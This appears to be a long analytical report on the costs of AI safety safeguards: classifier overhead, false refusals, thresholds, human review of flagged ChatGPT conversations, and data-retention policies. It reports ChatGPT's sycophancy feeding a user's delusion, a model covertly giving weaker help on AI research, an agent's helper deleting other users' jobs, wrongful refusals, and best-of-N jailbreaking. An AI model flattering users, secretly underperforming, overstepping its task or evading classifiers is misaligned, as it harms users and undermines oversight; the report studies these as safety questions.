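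Anthropic does not appear to have made the system cheaper by weakening it. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version and found one serious weakness, the lowest rate for any of the four designs. No tester found one method that worked on all the test questions. Anthropic ran these tests itself and changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds, and a rate based on one discovery is very imprecise. Even so, the cheaper version looks at least as good as the original.

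### What this does to the margin

Suppose a company spends 50 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, before paying for classifiers. The old design's 23.7% overhead would add 11.9 cents and lower the company's gross margin from 50% to about 38%. A 1% overhead would add half a cent and leave the margin at 49.5%. PitchBook thought Anthropic needed a gross margin of at least 40% to justify its valuation, so in this example the old design alone could have put the company below that level.

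Anthropic probably spends less than 50 cents. Downing estimates that the company spent under $3 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. On that estimate, the 2025 classifier design would have cost up to about $710 million, slightly more than the company's operating loss for the period, and the 2026 design up to $30 million.

Low screening overhead matters even more when a company has no spare chips. At 23.7% overhead, screening uses 19% of the compute available for serving customers. Reducing the overhead to 1% would cut that share to about 1% and let the company serve about 22% more requests on the same chips.

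### Google's probes and OpenAI's reasoning models

Google has also found that probes make screening much cheaper. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They warn that checking everything with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model and made a similar number of errors. They got better results by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cheaper combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini.

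OpenAI has reported much higher compute use for its Safety Reasoner, a model that reads a written policy and works out whether content breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which means it added up to 19% to the compute used for everything else. This may be far above what OpenAI normally uses, because it starts new products with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

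The next table converts these figures into cents per dollar of revenue, again assuming that inference costs 50 cents without safeguards.

| Screening method | Compute overhead | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A second model as capable as the first | About 100% | 50 cents |
| Anthropic's 2025 design | 23.7% | 11.9 cents |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, at its highest | 19% | 9.5 cents |
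| Anthropic's 2026 design | About 1% | 0.5 cents |
| Google's probe alone | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01 cents |

The methods do different jobs, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. Safety Reasoner also checks images and video, and OpenAI's staff can change its policies without retraining it. To save compute in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find relevant content and runs Safety Reasoner only on that. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, but they may then see some harmful content before OpenAI steps in.

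OpenAI has released two open-weight versions of this tool, which any company can use with its own rules. They could help small hosts that cannot afford to build a classifier. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the smaller version, with about 20 billion parameters, and the larger one, with 120 billion, both scored 82.9% on a set of moderation examples. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. But a host serving a model about the size of the smaller version could nearly double its compute by using the tool on every request, so it would also need a first stage that uses little compute.

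### False positives at a billion requests a day

Wrongful refusals can cost more than the compute needed to run a classifier. A service that handles a billion requests a day would turn away 3.8 million harmless requests daily if it wrongly refused 0.38% of them, and 500,000 if it wrongly refused 0.05%.

Suppose one in every 1,000 wrong refusals makes a customer cancel a subscription worth $240 a year. Each day's wrong refusals would then lose the company about $912,000 in annual subscription revenue at the higher rate and $120,000 at the lower one. If answering a request costs one cent, a compute overhead of 1% would cost $100,000 a day. These prices are invented, but they show how a cheap classifier can lose a company more in sales than it costs to run. An executive looking for savings might leave the classifier on and ask for fewer refusals.

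Most refusals will be mistakes even if the classifier is very good, because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a service that handles a billion requests a day receives 10,000 dangerous ones. If the classifier catches all of them but flags 500,000 requests in total, 98% of its flags are mistakes.

Mistakenly flagging a request does less harm if the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this "fallback" happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests. Still, a safeguard that affects up to one session in 20 will annoy many customers. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so customers who had paid for the better model had a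 particular reason to object. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Customers and researchers can quickly force a change to a safeguard they know about. Fable's documentation said the model would, without telling users, give less effective help with developing advanced AI models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It kept the safeguard and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

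### Limited coverage

The cheapest systems screen for only a few dangers. Anthropic's 1% figure comes from a system for weapons of mass destruction, and Google's probes screen for help with cyberattacks. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The distillation classifier limits the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it also protects Anthropic from cheaper rivals, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep it.

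Fraud gets less attention. Anthropic says Fable's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover scams without malware or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. It says separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, but does not say which. A low overhead for one topic is therefore weak evidence of how well a company screens for others.

Covering more topics would also raise the overhead. If ten topics each needed their own probe and each probe escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, the larger classifiers would have to process 55% of exchanges, and the overhead would be about 10%. A company could reduce the overhead by training one classifier to cover several topics, but the system would still cost more than one that covers only weapons, and each topic would add false positives.

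Coverage can also vary between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 uses a probe on every request and sends suspicious ones to a second model, as in Anthropic's earlier cascade. But biology and chemistry questions don't trigger a fallback as they do in Fable, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those areas, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That is a sensible reason to use different rules, but it lets a company truthfully say "we run classifiers on all our models" even though the classifiers on each model screen for different things.

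### Looser thresholds

A company can reduce refusals by changing the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that it blocks them anyway. It says the margin is adjustable and that it set a larger one for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic both tightened and loosened its classifiers in 2026. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. After temporarily suspending access, it brought the model back with a new cybersecurity classifier that it acknowledged flagged harmless coding requests more often. In August, a change to the biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5.1 followed in September with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because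 the new model was more capable, and its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Commercial pressure probably influenced some of these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safeguards and cut costs for some users in the same release, and suggests that new models now need updates that address customers' concerns. But the stricter cybersecurity classifier went against many customers' wishes, so the year's changes did not consistently loosen safeguards.

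A classifier could flag fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because the company has raised its flagging threshold. Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and a strict classifier flags 20,000, including all 20. The company could raise the threshold so that the classifier flags 3,000 requests but catches only 15 of the dangerous ones, or retrain the classifier so that it flags 3,000 and still catches all 20. In both cases, the company could announce 85% fewer flags.

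According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting its classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asking internal and external experts to comment, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could serve both good and bad ends. It gave no figures for how many of these the old and new versions missed, so outsiders cannot measure how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

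To balance the two kinds of error in Google's method, Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for far more than a single false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. A company under pressure to please customers could change those weights without changing the classifier or its running cost.

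Customers notice a classifier threshold that is too strict much sooner than one that is too loose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. Ordinary users have no similar way to notice when a classifier starts missing dangerous requests from other people.

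### Stale training data

An unchanged classifier can become less effective when users start doing something its training data didn't cover. In one of Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of harmful requests in very long ones. A redesigned probe, also trained on short prompts, missed only 3%. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

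The simple probe would have cost almost nothing to run before and after users began sending longer prompts. The main expense was the researchers' work to find the problem and design a better probe. Kramár and colleagues say they still haven't fully solved the problem for conversations that become harmful over several messages. Their chosen probe missed 26% of harmful requests in such conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

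Each new model adds maintenance work, because a probe reads the activations of only one model and the company has to train and test a new probe for each release. Training is cheap, but people have to attack the system to look for weaknesses, and Anthropic offered its testers up to $35,000 for the best results. Cunningham and colleagues say regular testing by people remains essential, because automated tests can lead researchers to improve a system only on a limited set of cases.

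If an AI company cut its safety engineers as deeply as X did, its classifiers would keep running and its compute bill would hardly change. The company would save the engineers' salaries immediately, but the classifiers might take months to fall behind new models and new forms of misuse.

Staff can update OpenAI's Safety Reasoner faster than a classifier because they edit a written policy instead of retraining a model. But Safety Reasoner needs more compute, and OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. A company therefore has to pay either for more compute on each request or for people to keep the training data up to date.

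### Classifiers that are not in use

Even an accurate, up-to-date classifier does nothing if a company doesn't connect it to the rest of its safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, no matter how good the classifier was. A company may also have a classifier that it never uses on live traffic.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found a possible example in the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. In 2025, Brooks spent about 300 hours in a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He had no history of mental illness, and he took around three weeks to break free of the delusion (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word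 ChatGPT conversation*).

Adler tested ChatGPT's messages to Brooks with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly. According to Futurism, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

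These results don't measure how well the classifiers would work across all users' conversations. Agreeing with a user is often harmless, and a classifier that flagged every agreeable answer would produce a huge number of false positives. To use the classifiers, OpenAI would have to compare Brooks's conversation with ordinary ones and choose a threshold, perhaps based on how often the labels appeared over several days. But a rate above 85% in such a long conversation would have been a good reason to look more closely.

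Futurism found no sign that OpenAI was using these classifiers in some other way, but noted that the company might have been doing so without disclosing it. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

The cost of compute is unlikely to explain the gap. A million words is roughly 1.3 million tokens, so at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, a classifier that read each message once would have cost about 13 cents for the whole conversation. Acting on the result could have cost OpenAI more, because it meant interrupting an enthusiastic user or paying someone to read the conversation.

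## Can human review keep up with flagged conversations?

OpenAI would need thousands of reviewers to read every ChatGPT conversation that suggests someone may be in danger. It could afford them, but the team it has described is small and focuses on users who may hurt other people.

### The size of the job

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to a report cited in Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). At the same rate, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations.

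OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once. The company warned that its estimates might change a lot, because these conversations are rare and hard to detect.

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the original 1.2 million people, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers. At $20 an hour, their pay would be $104 million a year. For 1.35 million people, OpenAI would need about 2,800 reviewers and $117 million a year. The five minutes and the hourly rate are assumptions, and the totals leave out managers, secure systems and time off.

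Reviewers would also have to read the false positives, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some of these to find a useful share of the real cases. If a classifier found 80% of the 1.35 million people but only one in four of its flags was correct, it would produce 4.32 million flags a week, more than three times the number of people at risk.

A company can reduce the work by triage, sorting cases by urgency so that people read only the most serious. In the table, which continues the same invented example, reviewers have more time for each urgent case.

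| What people read | Flags read each week | Time for each | Full-time reviewers | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 4.32 million | 5 minutes | 9,000 | $374 million |
| The most urgent 5% | 216,000 | 20 minutes | 1,800 | $75 million |
| The most urgent 1% | 43,200 | 20 minutes | 360 | $15 million |

Reading only the top 5% of flags cuts the pay bill by four-fifths, but much of the saving comes from leaving real cases unread. Of the 4.32 million flags, 1.08 million are correct, and reviewers would miss at least 864,000 of those even with perfect sorting. Triage on this scale is safe only if the software responds well to the people whose flagged conversations no reviewer reads.

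OpenAI relies on this approach for self-harm. In its August 2025 account of its safeguards, the company said it sent users to human reviewers when they seemed to be planning to harm others, but trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users with empathy and direct them to a crisis line. An updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version, according to OpenAI's automated grading.

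Teenagers are a partial exception. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress.

### How many reviewers does OpenAI have?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure showing whether human review keeps up with flagged conversations. In August 2025, it said that "a small team" reviewed threats to other people and could ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

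A team of 50 (an assumed number) could read 24,000 conversations a week at five minutes each, or one in 180 of the flags in the example above. But the example is about suicide, and OpenAI has not said how many conversations it flags for threats of violence, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the real team is too small for its workload.

Human review is more manageable for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 700 a day, which ten full-time reviewers could handle if each report took five minutes, although they would also have to look at images that turned out to be legal.

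Other cases take far longer than five minutes. Allan Brooks's million-word conversation with ChatGPT would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Several people may need to discuss a threat of violence. If a dozen employees each spent two hours on one account, they would use as much time as 288 five-minute reviews.

### Flags and reports that did not prevent harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court full transcripts under seal. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI also said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

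Both numbers could be right. In that case, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the danger, but the chatbot, rather than a person, kept responding. A larger review team would not have helped unless OpenAI had also started sending it conversations about self-harm.

Users can report harmful answers, but OpenAI may not reply. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test that the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran in September 2025. Its researchers set up an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day, they reported the 20 worst answers through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. The answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

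In the following two weeks, OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without making clear which report it was answering. The group counted the other 19 as unanswered. Reading all 20 at five minutes each would have taken less than two hours. OpenAI may have read some of them without replying, or treated 20 reports from one account as a single complaint. The researchers had also sometimes told ChatGPT that the material was for a presentation, which made it more willing to answer. Still, a real child using the form would have learned almost nothing about what happened to her reports.

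In the best-documented case, people did read the conversations. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

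In February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people, according to the authorities. The victims were her mother and half-brother, and five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then discovered that after the ban she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company did not contact the police in June 2025 because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it then required. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would report the same account to the police. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at catching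 users who return after a ban, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems detect possible violence.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when its rules had changed, but OpenAI did not answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). In his letter, O'Leary mentions changes "over the past several months", so at least some probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, which would have been a limited job because reviewers had already read those conversations.

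How OpenAI decided not to alert the police is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints in September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. He called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

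In either version of events, the reviewers had enough time to find the danger signs and argue about them. More staff might have helped OpenAI find the second account, but would not alone have changed the rule for contacting the police.

### The case against reading more

More human review exposes more private conversations to strangers, and a lower threshold for calling the police sends officers to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI explained its caution by telling the Globe and Mail that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims.

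The police could end up visiting many harmless people. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 users who have written about violence, of whom 50 are planning an attack. If the reviewers recognise all 50 and are wrong about only 1% of the others, they will report about 1,050 people to the police, about 1,000 of them harmless.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a legal duty to report more users. He argues that it would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. He concedes that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to police.

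Those totals would help outsiders judge both dangers, since a very low number of police reports might mean that a company was missing threats, and a sharp rise might mean it was reporting people too readily. OpenAI's transparency page lists the number of child-safety reports and the number of emergency requests governments made for user data (28 in the first half of 2026). Neither figure is a count of the users OpenAI reported to the police for threatening violence. In the letter, O'Leary promised to work on transparency about these reports.

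Geist's argument is stronger against calling the police than against reading a flagged conversation. A reviewer who reads a conversation and dismisses the flag has still intruded on the user's privacy, but that spares the user from being questioned by an armed officer about a short story. A company could also respond more mildly to what a reviewer finds, such as by limiting the account or, if the user has agreed beforehand, contacting a friend. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to notify if they might need support.

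### Project Lily

OpenAI hires people to read conversations for other purposes, despite privacy concerns. Cox found that the company was paying hundreds of contractors to read a "massive stream" of real ChatGPT prompts and rate the chatbot's replies. The programme, called Project Lily, is meant to improve ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

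The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first. But according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a contractor may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes where the person might live. OpenAI's documentation for its privacy filter says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Turning off the setting that shares chats for training does not remove earlier eligible chats from the programme, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026).

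If Project Lily employed 300 full-time contractors who spent five minutes on each conversation, they could read 144,000 a week. That would cover about a tenth of the 1.35 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning. Improving a model takes far fewer reviewers than helping people in danger, because a company can read a small sample of conversations and apply what it learns to everyone. To help one person in danger, a reviewer has to find that person's conversation, preferably on the same day.

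Project Lily also does some safety work. The documents Cox saw include instructions for contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop it from presenting itself as human. If their ratings prevented a few thousand conversations like Brooks's, they might do more good than the same people could do by reviewing flagged conversations. There is no sign that OpenAI took these workers from its safety team. But since OpenAI can recruit hundreds of people to read private chats and give them a reasonably secure place to do it, it could recruit more safety reviewers if it made them a priority.

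### Which decisions could AI make?

AI companies have a stronger case than Meta for giving review work to AI, because their reviewers read whole conversations instead of single posts. A current model can read a million words far faster than a person can and compare them with everything else the user has written, in most languages and at any hour. Using a model also spares users from having a stranger read their conversations. OpenAI already uses reasoning models, along with simpler classifiers, to decide which accounts to flag.

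Human judgement is an imperfect standard for measuring AI. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health conversations were acceptable, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. An AI reviewer that disagreed with one clinician in a quarter of cases would be doing about as well as a second clinician. Two people answering at random could agree about half the time. Judging whether a user will act on a threat is a different task from judging a chatbot's replies, and it may be harder because the reviewer rarely learns what happened afterwards.

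Companies also need to know whether their human reviewers are doing the reviews themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) reports that contractors lost their jobs or projects for using AI tools to review AI outputs, which the rules explicitly banned. If a company tests an AI reviewer against supposedly human decisions that another AI made, the two may agree simply because they make the same mistakes.

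AI is best suited to decisions where delay is dangerous and a mistake does little harm. It can put the most urgent flags first, show a user a crisis line, suggest a break or switch the conversation to a more cautious model. A user who is shown a crisis line by mistake may be annoyed but can carry on. Waiting hours for a human to approve showing it would defeat its purpose.

A mistaken ban is especially harmful to someone who depends on the account for work. A company could let AI suspend accounts in clear cases, as long as a person promptly reviewed any appeal. The mistaken bans at Meta show the risk of leaving appeals to another automated system.

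People should still decide whether to contact the police or a parent. Someone has to be accountable for these decisions, which depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the user has access to a gun or whether a parent is part of the problem. The decisions are rare enough for people to handle. If OpenAI sent 500 cases a week to this stage and each took ten hours of staff time, it would need 125 people. An AI system could prepare the file and point out evidence on both sides, which might cut those hours considerably.

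Dismissing flags is the hardest task to check if it is automated, though it seems the safest to automate because most flags are mistakes. If AI dismissed 4 million flags a week and was wrong about one in 10,000, it would miss 400 real emergencies. A random check of 1,000 dismissals would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. To find four a week on average, people would have to read 40,000 dismissals, which at five minutes each would take 83 full-time reviewers. Checking the dismissals closest to the threshold would be more efficient, but it would miss errors the system made with high confidence.

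A company that automated this step could therefore report excellent audit results for months without knowing how many people it had failed. Its flags would no longer pile up, so it would also lose the most obvious sign that it needed more staff.

### Was cost the cause?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI cut its review team, or refused to enlarge it, to save money. There is better evidence for growth and priorities as explanations.

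ChatGPT gained more than 100 million weekly users between October 2025 and February 2026. Even if the share of worrying conversations did not change, a review team that stayed the same size would have had about 11% less time for each case. The Pulitzer Center describes a group that cannot keep up, which is consistent with either this growth in users or a company decision not to pay for more reviewers. Only internal budgets or hiring records could distinguish the two.

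The evidence about priorities is clearer. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that before OpenAI understood how many disturbing conversations were taking place, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, which the law required it to report. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so there was no queue of such conversations for reviewers to fall behind on.

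The same investigation, in MIT Media Lab's copy, describes an even cheaper safeguard that OpenAI was slow to adopt. After a study of heavy users was published in March 2025, the company's safety researchers considered encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A reminder costs almost nothing to display, so running costs cannot explain the delay. Reminders might shorten sessions, which would be a commercial reason to hesitate, but the employees did not report that as the objection.

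Review would also cost little compared with OpenAI's other spending. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $40 billion a year, and even the 9,000 reviewers in the most expensive example would cost less than 1% of that. Thousands of reviewers would also need training and supervision, and more private data would leak. Even if these problems doubled the bill, a year of review would cost about 7% of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for that quarter alone.

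A company that can afford human review may still have a commercial motive to neglect it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems. An executive could give reviewers low priority because they bring in no revenue, without ever ordering a cut. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege instead that OpenAI was protecting its image, a motive that has little to do with the cost of serving users.

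Lawsuits are making inadequate review more expensive. Bond counted more than 30 against OpenAI and other AI companies over harms involving chatbot users, before the 30 new complaints in September. Florida has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation. A California court has combined several mental health cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*. The plaintiffs can ask the courts to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might show how many reviewers it employed, how many flags they left unread and whether managers turned down requests for more staff.

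## What becomes of logging and abuse investigations?

Logs cost little to store, but some customers refuse to use a service that keeps them. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30 days of logging a condition of using its Fable 5 model, but less than three months later it exempted eligible businesses. A cut to investigations would be harder to see, because companies publish some of the cases their investigators solve but not how many investigators they employ or how much traffic they examine.

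### Misuse that shows only in the logs

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse that an AI company can recognise only by comparing conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In her example, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools could detect an intruder. A security engineer might ask either question, but if both come from one account, they may be steps in a break-in.

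Logs can also expose an attacker through repetition. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping data. A classifier that judges each prompt separately might block 299 versions and pass the 300th, but a log would show the 299 earlier blocked attempts.

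Thieves who use a paying customer's account are harder still to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms. They stole API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI account, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If the provider had kept only seven days of logs and discovered the theft at the end of those three weeks, it could have examined only the last week of activity.

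Logs also let a company check what happened while another safeguard wasn't working. From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting left all traffic from Anthropic's outside feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting also stopped the system from recording flags, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had exchanged 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic used a newer model to search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised attack tests, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. If it had deleted this traffic after 30 days, it could have checked only about one month of the eleven. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's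 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In another incident, Anthropic had no log to search because it did not record the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this. Neither gap appears to have come from cost cutting.

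### Who keeps what, and for how long

Providers usually keep business customers' data for about 30 days, and large customers can often negotiate an exemption. The table draws on Anthropic's *API and data retention*, OpenAI's terms for developers and an answer from a Microsoft employee, Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. Google's row covers Claude models sold through Google Cloud, not Google's own Gemini models.

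| Company | Usual period | Who can read the data | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days, or up to two years for flagged content | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | Zero data retention with approval; Fable and Mythos need express permission |
| OpenAI | 30 days, a limit it set in 2023 | For zero-retention customers, no staff except where federal law requires it | Zero data retention or "modified abuse monitoring", both with approval |
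| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Up to 30 days, as of February 2025 | Neither OpenAI nor other customers | Modified abuse monitoring, with approval |
| Google (Claude models) | 30 days for Fable and Mythos | Data stays in Google Cloud | Express permission from Anthropic for Fable and Mythos |

Anthropic's position on its other models is less clear than the table suggests. The company says in its developer documentation that it keeps conversation content by default only for Fable and Mythos, but it also calls 30 days the "standard" setting.

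Under modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI leaves a customer's prompts and answers out of its abuse logs, except in rare cases involving images and files. It makes exempt customers responsible for their own users' behaviour. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for either exemption, so it could impose a rule like Anthropic's without rewriting its terms. Users of the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude cannot get zero data retention.

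Even under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An investigator might therefore see that an account triggered a weapons classifier 40 times in a week but be unable to read what the user asked.

### The price of insisting on logs

Storage is a tiny part of what a log costs a provider. Suppose a business spends $1 million a year on input to Fable 5.1, at $10 per million tokens. That buys 100 billion tokens, or about 400 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. A 30-day log would hold about 33 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost $8 a year. Even if backups and search indexes multiplied that by 100, storage would cost less than 0.1% of the sale. But the provider could lose the whole $1 million if the customer refused the log.

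Anthropic took that risk on June 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It classed both as "Covered Models", a label for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and so more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required at least 30 days of data retention on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Customers could keep zero data retention only for older models. Anthropic enforced the rule through software as well as by contract, and the API rejected requests to Fable 5 from any workspace with retention turned off.

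Microsoft objected almost at once. On June 10, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* says Microsoft told employees to use its own alternatives. The reported concern was about customer data and confidential information, which another company would now hold. Microsoft is unlikely to have objected to retention in general, since it kept its Azure OpenAI customers' prompts for up to 30 days.

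*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private test questions, and that many businesses also declined to use the model.

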